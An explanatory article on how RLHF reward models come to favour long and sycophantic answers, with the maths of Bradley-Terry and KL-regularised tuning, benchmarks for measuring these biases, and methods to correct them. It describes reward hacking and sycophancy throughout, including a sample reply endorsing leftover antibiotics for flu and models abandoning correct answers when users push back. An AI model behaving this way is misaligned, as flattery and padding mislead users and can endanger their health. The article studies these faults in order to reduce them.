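# Regularising reward models against sycophancy and excess length

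## How does a reward model shape a language model, and what can be regularised?

A language model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant, so developers tune it further on human judgements of its answers, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second neural network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they pick, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a substitute for the actual quality of the answer, called the true reward. Reward models tend to score longer answers higher than their quality justifies (length bias) and to reward sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or sound judgement. A regulariser is a term or constraint that developers add to training, or to the reward itself, to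 discourage these biases.

Sycophancy made the news in April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how the model admiringly agreed with a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet". Excess length is less alarming, but it can arise in the same way, and the same mathematics applies to both.

### From preference pairs to a tuned model

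RLHF takes three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers until it follows instructions. Next, they collect human preferences and train the reward model on them. Finally, they tune the language model, now called the policy, to earn a high reward. They use a frozen copy from before this last step, called the reference policy, to limit how far the policy moves from where it started.

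A preference pair consists of one prompt and two answers, with a label for the better one. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred answer is a draft of a polite apology with a new deadline. The rejected one begins "Just say you were busy and didn't have time."

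Most reward models turn such labels into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, which Zeng and colleagues derive from the theory of choice. Suppose a person perceives each answer's reward plus a random error, and picks the answer with the larger sum. If the errors are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the probability that answer A beats answer B on prompt x is

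P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score r(x, y) for answer y. Training minimises the average, over all pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the winning answer and y_l the losing one. A pair costs 0.31 if the winner scores one point ahead and 1.31 if it scores one point behind. Nothing in the loss refers to the reason why an answer won. Correctness, tone and length all act through the same gap in score.

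The tuning step needs a brake, because the reward model is accurate only on answers that resemble its training data. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty and maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference policy and β a number that the developer chooses. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π/π_ref). An answer that the policy writes ten times as often as the reference policy contributes log 10, about 2.3, so with β = 0.1 it carries a charge of 0.23 reward points. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, applied the charge at each token (the word fragments in which models read and write) to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. Lambert describes a KL penalty as the most popular regulariser in RLHF as of 2026.

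This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x), a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows the direction in which training moves the policy.

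### How a small bias grows

In an invented example, someone asks at what temperature water boils at sea level. A good answer gives 100 °C and stops. A padded answer praises the question, remarks that boiling points matter in cooking and science, gives 100 °C, and repeats it in a closing summary. If the padding adds 60 tokens and the reward rises by 0.002 per token, the padded answer scores 0.12 higher. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy then multiplies the odds of the padded answer over the short one by e^1.2, or about 3.3.

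A user with the flu might feel sure that last year's leftover antibiotics will clear it up. A sycophantic language model would reply, "You're right, and it's smart to act early. Finish the pack and you'll soon feel better." Antibiotics do nothing against a flu virus, but the reply is warm and confident, and a hurried labeller may well prefer it to a correction. A reward model trained on enough such labels will score the flattering reply higher too.

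Both answers are cases of reward hacking, which means raising the reward model's score without raising the true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition that requires the true reward to fall. Under that definition, the padded answer counts only if the padding does some harm, such as wasting the reader's time.

The effect on average length is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose the lengths of the reference policy's answers follow a normal distribution with mean 200 and standard deviation 50 tokens, the reward rises by 0.002 per token, and everything else in the reward is unrelated to length. The optimum multiplies the probability of length L by exp(0.002 L / 0.1) = exp(0.02 L). A normal curve times an exponential is again a normal curve with the same spread, but its mean moves by

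slope × variance / β = 0.002 × 50² / 0.1 = 50 tokens.

The mean answer length rises from 200 to 250 tokens. Half of the answers now exceed 250 tokens, up from 16% under the reference policy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the general form of this result for several correlated features at once.

The bias behind the shift is small. Fifty extra tokens raise the reward by 0.1 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two responses are otherwise tied, this raises the predicted chance that the longer one is preferred from 50% to 52.5%. In a sample of 400 comparisons, the standard error is also 2.5 percentage points, so a developer could easily miss the bias.

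A β of 0.1 is not especially low. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05 in most of its reinforcement learning runs and 0.0325 with its larger reward models. In the example, those values would add 100 and 154 tokens. The comparison is rough, though, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies.

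Developers can also use a reward model without tuning the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score, so only the ranking matters. If the score depended only on length, best-of-4 would raise the mean length in the example to about 251 tokens, whether the slope was 0.002 per token or a tenth of that. If the score also depends on other qualities, the slope matters again because it sets how much length counts relative to them.

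*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true reward changes as optimisation against a learned reward model increases. Because human labels are expensive, the study replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. It then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels. As best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning raised the smaller models' scores, the gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed d(a − b·d) under best-of-N and d(a − b·log d) under reinforcement learning, where a and b are fitted constants. For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is only about 10 even when N = 60,000. Reinforcement learning used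 far more divergence for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

### Tuning without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the optimum around. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Substituting the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves a loss that contains the policy and the reference policy and no reward model:

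loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]).

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref), so any answer that has become more likely than it was under the reference policy has a positive reward. DPO matches RLHF only under certain assumptions, which *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) examines.

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train without a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Smaller models and models with smaller KL budgets extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length.

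### Why preference data leave room for a bias

Training a reward model on more data brings slow returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds, in theory and in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, that the gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. When data are the limiting factor, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the gain by about 12%. This is a favourable case because the gold model supplies the labels. Apart from random noise, they contain no bias that the gold score lacks, whereas human labels may be biased in ways that true reward is not.

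Many different rewards fit the same preferences. Some of the differences are harmless. Rafailov and colleagues prove, for example, that adding a constant to every answer's score on a given prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. But suppose that in every training pair the better answer is one point higher in quality and 100 tokens longer. A reward equal to quality, a reward of 0.01 per token, and any weighted average of the two all produce the same gap in every pair, so they fit the labels equally well, and more pairs of the same kind can't distinguish them. These rewards differ on answers that are long without being good, which a policy starts to write once length raises its reward. Length is then a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts preference in the data without making the answer better. Real data are less extreme, but only pairs in which the shorter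 answer is better provide evidence against rewarding length.

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) deliberately made an agreeable opening correlate with the preferred reply. Their prompts stated an answer and expressed doubt about it. "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred reply in 80% of pairs and the rejected reply in the other 20%. A Bradley-Terry model that used only this opening would score replies containing it log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points, higher. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the opening by roughly a million. If the reference policy used it once in a thousand replies, the tuned policy would use it in 99.9% of them. A real reward model also learns other features, so this is an extreme case, but it shows how an 80:20 split in the labels can become near certainty in the policy.

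### Three places for a constraint

A developer can intervene while the reward model trains, after it has finished, or while the policy trains. These options differ mainly in how much the developer must know about the bias beforehand.

A constraint in the reward model's training loss changes what the model learns. Wang, Zhao and colleagues sort answers into bins by length and add a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss whenever the distribution of rewards differs between bins. To do this, the developer has to name the spurious feature, measure it on every training answer, and be right that it is spurious. If longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more, forcing the bins to have similar reward distributions removes useful signal along with the bias. A correction that lowers the true reward in this way is called overcorrection.

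Developers can edit the finished score without retraining the reward model. The simplest edit is r'(x, y) = r(x, y) − g · φ(x, y), where φ is a feature such as length in tokens and g is an estimate of how strongly the score depends on it. Developers obtain g from a sample of scored answers, so they need to identify the feature, measure it and estimate the size of the bias. In the length example, subtracting 0.002 per token brings the mean length back to 200 tokens, but subtracting 0.004 lowers it to 150 and reverses the bias. If half of the original slope reflected real quality, the right amount to subtract would have been 0.001, but developers cannot tell from the scores alone how much of the slope did.

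The KL penalty in the policy's objective can be applied without knowing what the bias is, since it needs only a reference policy and a value for β. But it also limits useful changes. In the same simple model, doubling β to 0.2 halves the length shift to 25 tokens and also halves the movement on every good feature that increases the reward. The penalty doesn't correct habits that the reference policy already has. Gao and colleagues found that, in their setting, a KL penalty affected the gold score much as early stopping would, though they warned that this result might depend heavily on training settings.

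The distinction between editing the score and constraining the policy is partly a matter of labelling. Lamparth and colleagues subtract a fixed penalty per token from the reward during reinforcement learning, which could be described either way, and many implementations include the KL penalty in the reward. DPO leaves fewer options because it produces no finished score before training the policy, so a correction has to go into the preference pairs or the single loss that trains the policy.

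## How are verbosity and sycophancy measured?

Developers can test for a bias by scoring a fixed set of answers with the reward model and checking how the scores vary with length or agreement, or by examining answers that the tuned policy writes. Testing the reward model takes less compute because it needs no training run, but it covers only the answers in the set, and a tuned policy writes different ones.

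Suppose a reward model adds 0.002 points per token up to 300 tokens and nothing after that. On test answers of 100 to 300 tokens, the slope of reward against length is 0.002. If the tuned policy mostly writes answers of 300 to 400 tokens, the slope on those is zero, and a developer who still subtracts 0.002 points per token takes off 0.2 points for 100 tokens that added no reward. Lamparth and colleagues make the general point that how much a reward relies on a feature depends on the set of answers as well as on the reward model.

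Choosing a reward model by its benchmark score alone is also unsafe, because a high score doesn't guarantee a good policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that tuning can go significantly worse when the reward model and the policy come from different model families.

### Length in the reward

The pooled correlation is the correlation between reward and length across the answers to all prompts. The within-prompt correlation is calculated separately for each prompt, then averaged over prompts. The two can differ greatly because some prompts call for longer answers than others, and a reward model may give generally higher scores to the answers to some prompts.

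Suppose prompt A is a simple factual question with answers of 100 and 200 tokens, both scored 1. Prompt B asks for a travel plan and has answers of 500 and 600 tokens, both scored 3. The mean length is 350 tokens and the mean score is 2, so the pooled slope is

Σ(length − 350)(score − 2) / Σ(length − 350)² = 800 / 170,000 ≈ 0.0047 points per token.

The reward model gives the same score to both answers to each prompt, so the slope of reward against length within each prompt is zero. The pooled correlation between reward and length is nevertheless 0.97, which can look like a severe length bias.

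A developer who subtracts the pooled slope gets scores of 0.53 and 0.06 for prompt A, and 0.65 and 0.18 for prompt B. The shorter answer to each prompt now scores 0.47 points higher. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the shorter answer by about 110. The pooled correlation is now exactly zero, so a developer who checked only that number would think the correction had worked.

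The gap between the two prompts may be meaningless, because adding a constant to every score on one prompt has no effect on tuning. Lowering both scores on prompt B by 2 brings the pooled slope to zero, and lowering them by 4 makes it −0.0047, but the optimal policy stays the same. Lamparth and colleagues note this weakness in their own pooled measure of reliance and give a variant that these shifts don't affect.

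Pooling can also hide a real bias. If the answers to prompt A scored 3.0 and 3.2 and those to prompt B scored 1.0 and 1.2, the longer answer would score higher on both prompts, by 0.002 points per token. The pooled slope would be −0.0046, and a developer who corrected for it would more than triple the bias.

The correlation between reward and length within each prompt is more relevant than the correlation pooled across prompts, because best-of-N sampling and, in effect, policy tuning compare answers to the same prompt. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports both. Over the answers in RewardBench 2, the pooled rank correlation was 0.61 for an older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, and 0.27 for the much newer Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Across 64 answers drawn for each AlpacaEval prompt, the within-prompt correlation averaged 0.10 in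 absolute value over five reward models. The two measurements used different answers, so the drop isn't all due to pooling.

Neither correlation can separate padding from content, since a longer answer to the same question may be better. Fein and colleagues therefore ran a test that holds correctness fixed. For each problem in a set of grade-school maths problems, they collected a concise correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a verbose rewrite of the correct answer. The concise answers averaged 171 words and the verbose ones 477. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or verbose.

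The DeBERTa model picked the correct answer more often when it was verbose. Several newer models picked it less often when it was verbose, so extra words could make them pick a wrong answer. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B was one of these, despite its positive pooled correlation of 0.27. A developer who looked only at the correlation would have adjusted the model's length bias in the wrong direction, at least for maths. A language model wrote the verbose versions, so they may differ from the concise ones in more than length. The test is also hard to apply to open-ended questions, because few have an answer that can be stretched to 477 words without changing what it says.

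### Length in the policy's answers

The simplest measure of a policy's verbosity is the mean length of its answers to a fixed set of prompts. This shows whether a length correction took effect, but not whether it removed useful content. Evaluators therefore also measure quality, usually as the share of comparisons the policy wins against a baseline. The judge is often a language model, and these models also tend to prefer longer answers.

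AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark of this kind, has 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily length changes the result. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own standard answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

Their length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

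P(model wins) = σ(model term + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + instruction term).

ΔL is the model's answer length minus the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the fitted strength of the length effect for that model. The tanh function flattens out, so the length term barely changes between a very long answer and an extremely long one. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting, the length term is removed and the predicted probabilities are averaged over all instructions.

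Suppose the model and instruction terms sum to −0.4, φ is 1, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(1), or 0.76, so the predicted chance of winning is σ(0.36), or 59%. Without the length term, it would be σ(−0.4), or 40%.

The adjustment narrowed the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for one of two anonymous models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. The comparison covered 38 models and the p-value for the improvement was 0.07, so the evidence that the adjustment improves the ranking is only suggestive. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that Chatbot Arena voters may also like long answers for bad reasons.

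Length-controlled win rates still depend somewhat on length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to obey word limits and then varied the limit. Its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. Part of that variation may reflect real differences in quality, because a model that has to answer in a tenth of the usual space will leave out things that matter. But six points is as large as many reported gains from new training methods, so a method could appear to improve quality when it has only changed length.

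The adjustment can also fail to reflect people's opinions of the answers. *Explaining Length Bias* compared both win rates with human judgements for GPT-4 answers written under three prompts.

| Prompt to GPT-4 | Human win rate | Unadjusted win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Higher quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

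In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), the unadjusted rate was closer to the human rate than the length-controlled one in all three cases. The adjustment may still be right, since it is meant to remove an effect of length that the human judges may share. But people may be right to prefer a detailed answer, and the regression treats any advantage that goes with length as bias. On these numbers, the length-controlled rate is too high for a model whose answers are too short.

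*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression can estimate the effect of length only if each model gives both long and short answers, which AlpacaEval does not check. If every answer from a tuned policy is longer than the baseline's, the estimate at equal length is an extrapolation. This matters most for the policies that reward tuning has changed most. The regression can also be deliberately manipulated. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters except where they were good and about as long as the baseline's. The unadjusted win rate was 3.7%, but a plain version of the regression gave 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the unadjusted rate.

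Yuan and colleagues state a length limit in the prompt instead of adjusting for length afterwards. For each AlpacaEval instruction, they set the limit to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and any answer over it loses automatically. One version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49.3% of prompts. This method removes the advantage of writing more and measures something users often want. However, it tests whether a model can be brief on request, so a model could pass and still write too much when the prompt sets no limit.

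### What the reward-model benchmarks test

Benchmarks for reward models mostly measure accuracy, which is how often the model gives the highest score to the answer labelled as best. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. Most prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing gets 25%. In the ties domain, a question such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has several correct answers, and a good reward model scores all of them above the wrong ones without favouring one correct answer too strongly.

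None of the six domains in the 2025 benchmark by Malik and colleagues targets length or sycophancy, so a length bias lowers a model's score only where a wrong answer is longer. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored highest in the 2025 paper, with 84.1%, and still led the leaderboard when Fein and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper. The same model penalised verbose correct answers in Fein and colleagues' maths test.

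RM-Bench directly tests how style affects a reward model's judgements. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes how the benchmark is built. A language model rewrites the correct and incorrect answers so that each exists in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons. The correct answer has the richer style in the easy split, the styles match in the normal split, and the incorrect answer has the richer style in the hard split.

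Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B that scored 87.6% on the easy split, 70.6% on the normal split and 42.4% on the hard split. Guessing would score 50% on each, so style outweighed correctness in more than half of the hard comparisons. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured 44.6% to 60.0% for five other reward models before applying any correction.

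A reward model that always preferred the plainer answer would score 100% on RM-Bench's hard split and 0% on its easy split. The hard score alone would make this overcorrected model look unbiased, so reports need to include the easy and normal scores too. The hard split also mixes length bias with formatting bias. In two of its three pairings the incorrect answer is longer, but in the third both answers are detailed and their styles differ only in formatting. RM-Bench covers chat, code, maths and safety, but it doesn't test whether the reward model favours answers that agree with the user.

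JudgeBiasBench covers a wider range of biases, and tests judges as well as reward models. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) applies it to 11 generative judges, which write out a verdict, and seven reward models, which output a single score. The generative judges include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Evaluations such as AlpacaEval depend on judges of this kind, so the errors JudgeBiasBench finds in a judge also affect the win rates it produces. Liu and colleagues report one accuracy figure per reward model on this benchmark, which makes the models easy to compare but can't show whether one bias shrank while another grew.

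Arena-StyleConflict is a test built from real human votes, in which style favours the answer people voted against. Four of five reward models scored below 50% on it, and the lowest scored 20.3%. Human votes make it more realistic than tests that use rewritten answers, but people may have voted for the answer they liked more rather than the better one.

### Agreement with right and wrong users

Length can be measured by counting words, but sycophancy has no equivalent count. Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, and praise only when it is undeserved, so every measure of sycophancy requires a way to establish what the right response would have been.

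One approach is to use questions with known answers. SycophancyEval, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues introduced in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), has four tasks for tuned language models:

- The user asks for comments on a poem, an argument or a maths solution, and mentions liking it, disliking it or having written it. The measure is how much the comments warm or cool compared with a neutral request.
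- The user challenges a factual answer with a remark such as "Are you sure?", and the evaluator records whether the model changes it.
- The user suggests an answer while asking the question, and the evaluator records how far accuracy moves.
- The user attributes a poem to the wrong poet, and the evaluator records whether the model repeats the mistake.

Researchers can score answers to the factual questions against an answer key. To rate the warmth of a comment, they need a judge, usually another language model, which may misclassify politeness as flattery.

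The challenge task measures a flip rate, the share of answers that change under pressure. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. After a challenge, it changes 20 correct answers to wrong ones and 10 wrong answers to correct ones. Its flip rate is 30%, it has changed 25% of its correct answers (20 of 80), and its accuracy has fallen by 10 percentage points. Papers can report any of these three numbers as the effect of a challenge. Some answers would also change if the question were repeated without pressure, so a flip rate needs to be compared with the rate of change on a neutral repeat.

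Fein and colleagues applied a similar idea to reward models, using terms from earlier work by Fanous and colleagues. Progressive sycophancy is agreement with a user who suggests the correct answer, and regressive sycophancy is agreement with a user who suggests an incorrect one. Fein and colleagues first kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the prompt contained no suggestion. Then they added the user's suggestion and counted how often the model favoured the suggested answer. Ideally, the model would still score the correct answer highest, whatever the user suggested.

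| Reward model | Agrees with incorrect user | Agrees with correct user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Both columns matter because a reward model that always sided against the user would score 0% in each, which is perfect in the first but useless in the second. AllenAI-Llama-8B and DeBERTa do about equally badly when the user is wrong, but the AllenAI model almost always agrees with a correct user, whereas DeBERTa agrees about equally often whether the user is right or wrong. DeBERTa may be sensitive to any change in the prompt rather than sycophantic. It had ranked the correct answer highest on every one of these questions, yet it dropped that answer 40% of the time when the user endorsed it.

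Because of the filter, each reward model is tested on a different set of questions, and some of a weak model's questions get into its set by luck, so the rates don't strictly rank the models. Still, Skywork-Llama-8B, a shorter name for the RewardBench 2 leader, sided with an incorrect user on 31% of the questions it could otherwise answer, which can't be seen from its RewardBench 2 results.

### Flattery without an answer key

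Social sycophancy means affirming a user's actions or self-image too readily, for example when they ask whether they were right to skip a wedding or whether their business plan is any good. Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) measured it by comparing how often language models and people endorse the actions of someone asking for advice. Some of their cases came from an online forum whose members had already judged that person to be in the wrong.

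Human responses are a debatable reference point for the measure. Strangers on a forum may be harsher than a good adviser, and a model that endorses more often than they do is not wrong in every extra case. Evaluators also need to label thousands of replies as endorsing or not, and in practice they use a language model to do it. Two sets of sycophancy labels for the same advice dataset can differ.

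In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) assess each claim the user makes instead of comparing the model with people. Their grader, a language model with worked examples in its prompt, gives the claim one of seven validity labels, such as valid, contested, unsupported or unverifiable. It then rates the reply on a seven-point scale from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The grader flags inappropriate agreement if the claim called for correction and the reply did not challenge it. For example, agreeing that the Earth is round raises the agreement score but does not trigger the flag.

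The grader is paired with SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement. The messages vary in topic, stakes, how open the user seems to disagreement, and the kind of pressure, such as flattery or an appeal to authority. The types of pressure are not cleanly separated. When two other language models checked a sample of 210 messages, both detected the intended tactic in 75.7% of them, but both judged it dominant in only 23.3%. A breakdown by type of pressure would therefore be hard to interpret. Each test also consists of a single message, so it can't show whether a model gives way over a long conversation.

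The flag that Bhattacharjee and colleagues use excludes inappropriate pushback, which means strongly challenging a valid claim, so a policy that disputed everything would have a rate of zero. As with the hard split of RM-Bench, a low number can mean either that a correction worked or that it went too far. Telling the two apart requires checking how the policy treats users who are right.

The grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 275 of 299 replies, or 92%, and matched expert labels on 92.9% of a further 99. The three labellers were authors of the paper who discussed their disagreements before settling on final labels, so outsiders might agree less. An error rate of 8% also distorts the results in a way that is easy to work out. If the grader wrongly flags 8% of acceptable replies and misses 8% of bad ones, a true rate p shows up as

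0.08 + 0.84 p.

A policy with a true rate of 10% then appears to have a rate of 16.4%, and one with a true rate of 13% appears to have a rate of 18.9%. Both estimates are about 6 points too high, but the difference between the policies shrinks only from 3 points to 2.5, so this kind of error distorts comparisons much less than absolute rates.

Comparisons between policies are unreliable if the grader's errors depend on the policy. If the grader tends to read short, blunt replies as challenging the user, a length penalty could lower measured sycophancy without changing what the policy endorses. Liu and colleagues used one language model, Claude Sonnet 5, to rate the quality, unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy of their policies' answers. Using a judge separate from the reward model is sensible, because the policy was not tuned to its ratings. But if that judge mistakes brevity for candour,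 all three ratings could improve when only the length has changed.

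## Does reward training cause verbosity and sycophancy?

Removing a bias from the reward only undoes that bias's effect on the policy. Suppose the reference policy agrees with a user's false claim 60% of the time, and the reward model scores agreeing replies 0.05 points higher than corrections. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by e^0.5, so the rate rises to 71%. Removing the 0.05-point advantage returns the rate to 60%, so most of the sycophancy remains. The effect of correcting the reward therefore depends on where the behaviour came from. For length, the evidence points fairly clearly to the reward model. For sycophancy, studies have reached different conclusions, partly because they measure different things.

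### Length gains under a learned reward

The most direct evidence on length comes from models that are now several generations old. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tuned Llama-7B policies using three preference datasets and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used for RLHF. WebGPT has human labels on answers to open-ended questions. Stack takes its labels from upvotes on technical StackExchange answers. RLCD has pairs of replies written by a language model, which was instructed to be helpful for the better reply and unhelpful for the worse one.

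To separate length from everything else, they sorted answers into 20-token bins and compared the rewards of tuned and untuned answers within each bin. They also trained policies without any reward model, using only

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target length of 120 to 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. This reward ignores what the answer says.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
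| Mean tokens before tuning | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens, learned reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Mean tokens, length-only reward | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over untuned policy, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over untuned policy, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is unreliable because few tuned answers were as short as the untuned ones. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%. Binning by length also counts any reward for the extra content in longer answers as a length gain, such as the reward for explaining a second possible cause of a software fault.

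Simulated annotators built on OpenAI models preferred the length-only policies to the untuned ones about as often as they preferred the policies trained on human or synthetic preferences. Each win rate comes from 500 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the differences between the two rewards are within noise.

A preference for long answers among the annotators can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight untuned answers gave a mean of 141 tokens and a win rate of only 48%. The length-only policy did better with 118 tokens. Without the KL penalty, its answers grew to 167 tokens and its win rate fell to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty rules out easy ways to reach the target length, such as repetition, so the policy learns to be more descriptive instead. The learned reward may also have taught the policies other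 things that this evaluation could not detect.

The labels favoured longer answers only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the label in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Yet the average within-prompt correlation between reward and length was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively, and it was highest for WebGPT, whose labels favoured length least. Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs through training and found that the reward model gave most of them nearly equal scores. Its confident predictions usually favoured the longer answer, even when they were wrong. Length seems to have been one of the few features that were easy to learn from the data, and even balancing the pairs by length left a correlation of 0.62 on RLCD.

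Changes to the PPO stage, such as the stronger KL penalty, generally shortened the answers but never brought them back to their original length, so Singhal and colleagues blame the reward models rather than the algorithm. However, several newer reward models penalised verbose correct answers in the maths test by Fein and colleagues, so a developer has to measure the direction of the bias before correcting it.

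### What labellers reward

For sycophancy, the usual explanation starts with the people who label the data. Sharma and colleagues, who created SycophancyEval, tested this explanation on 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. Each comparison gave +1, 0 or −1. They then fitted a logistic regression,

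P(A preferred) = σ(Σ α_i φ_i),

where φ_i is the comparison on feature i and α_i is its weight. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out labels. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data managed about 72%, so the named features capture nearly as much of the labellers' behaviour as a large network did.

A single feature changed a response's chance of winning by up to about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped. Moving from 50% to 56% requires a reward difference of only 0.24 under the Bradley-Terry model, but with β = 0.1, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of such a feature by about 11.

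The regression gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong, so labellers who liked agreement mainly when the user was right could produce some of the same effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined this directly by grading the validity of users' claims in three preference datasets. They calculated how often the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other, minus how often it was less agreeable.

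| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreement weak and note that it is often largest where agreement is appropriate, which undercuts the idea that people simply want flattery. But optimisation can magnify a weak preference in the labels. Leaving out ties, the more agreeable reply won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52.5% in Community Alignment. In the earlier length example, a 52.5% preference was enough to make the average answer a quarter longer. A reward model may also learn a general preference for agreement from pairs in which the user was right, without learning when agreement is appropriate.

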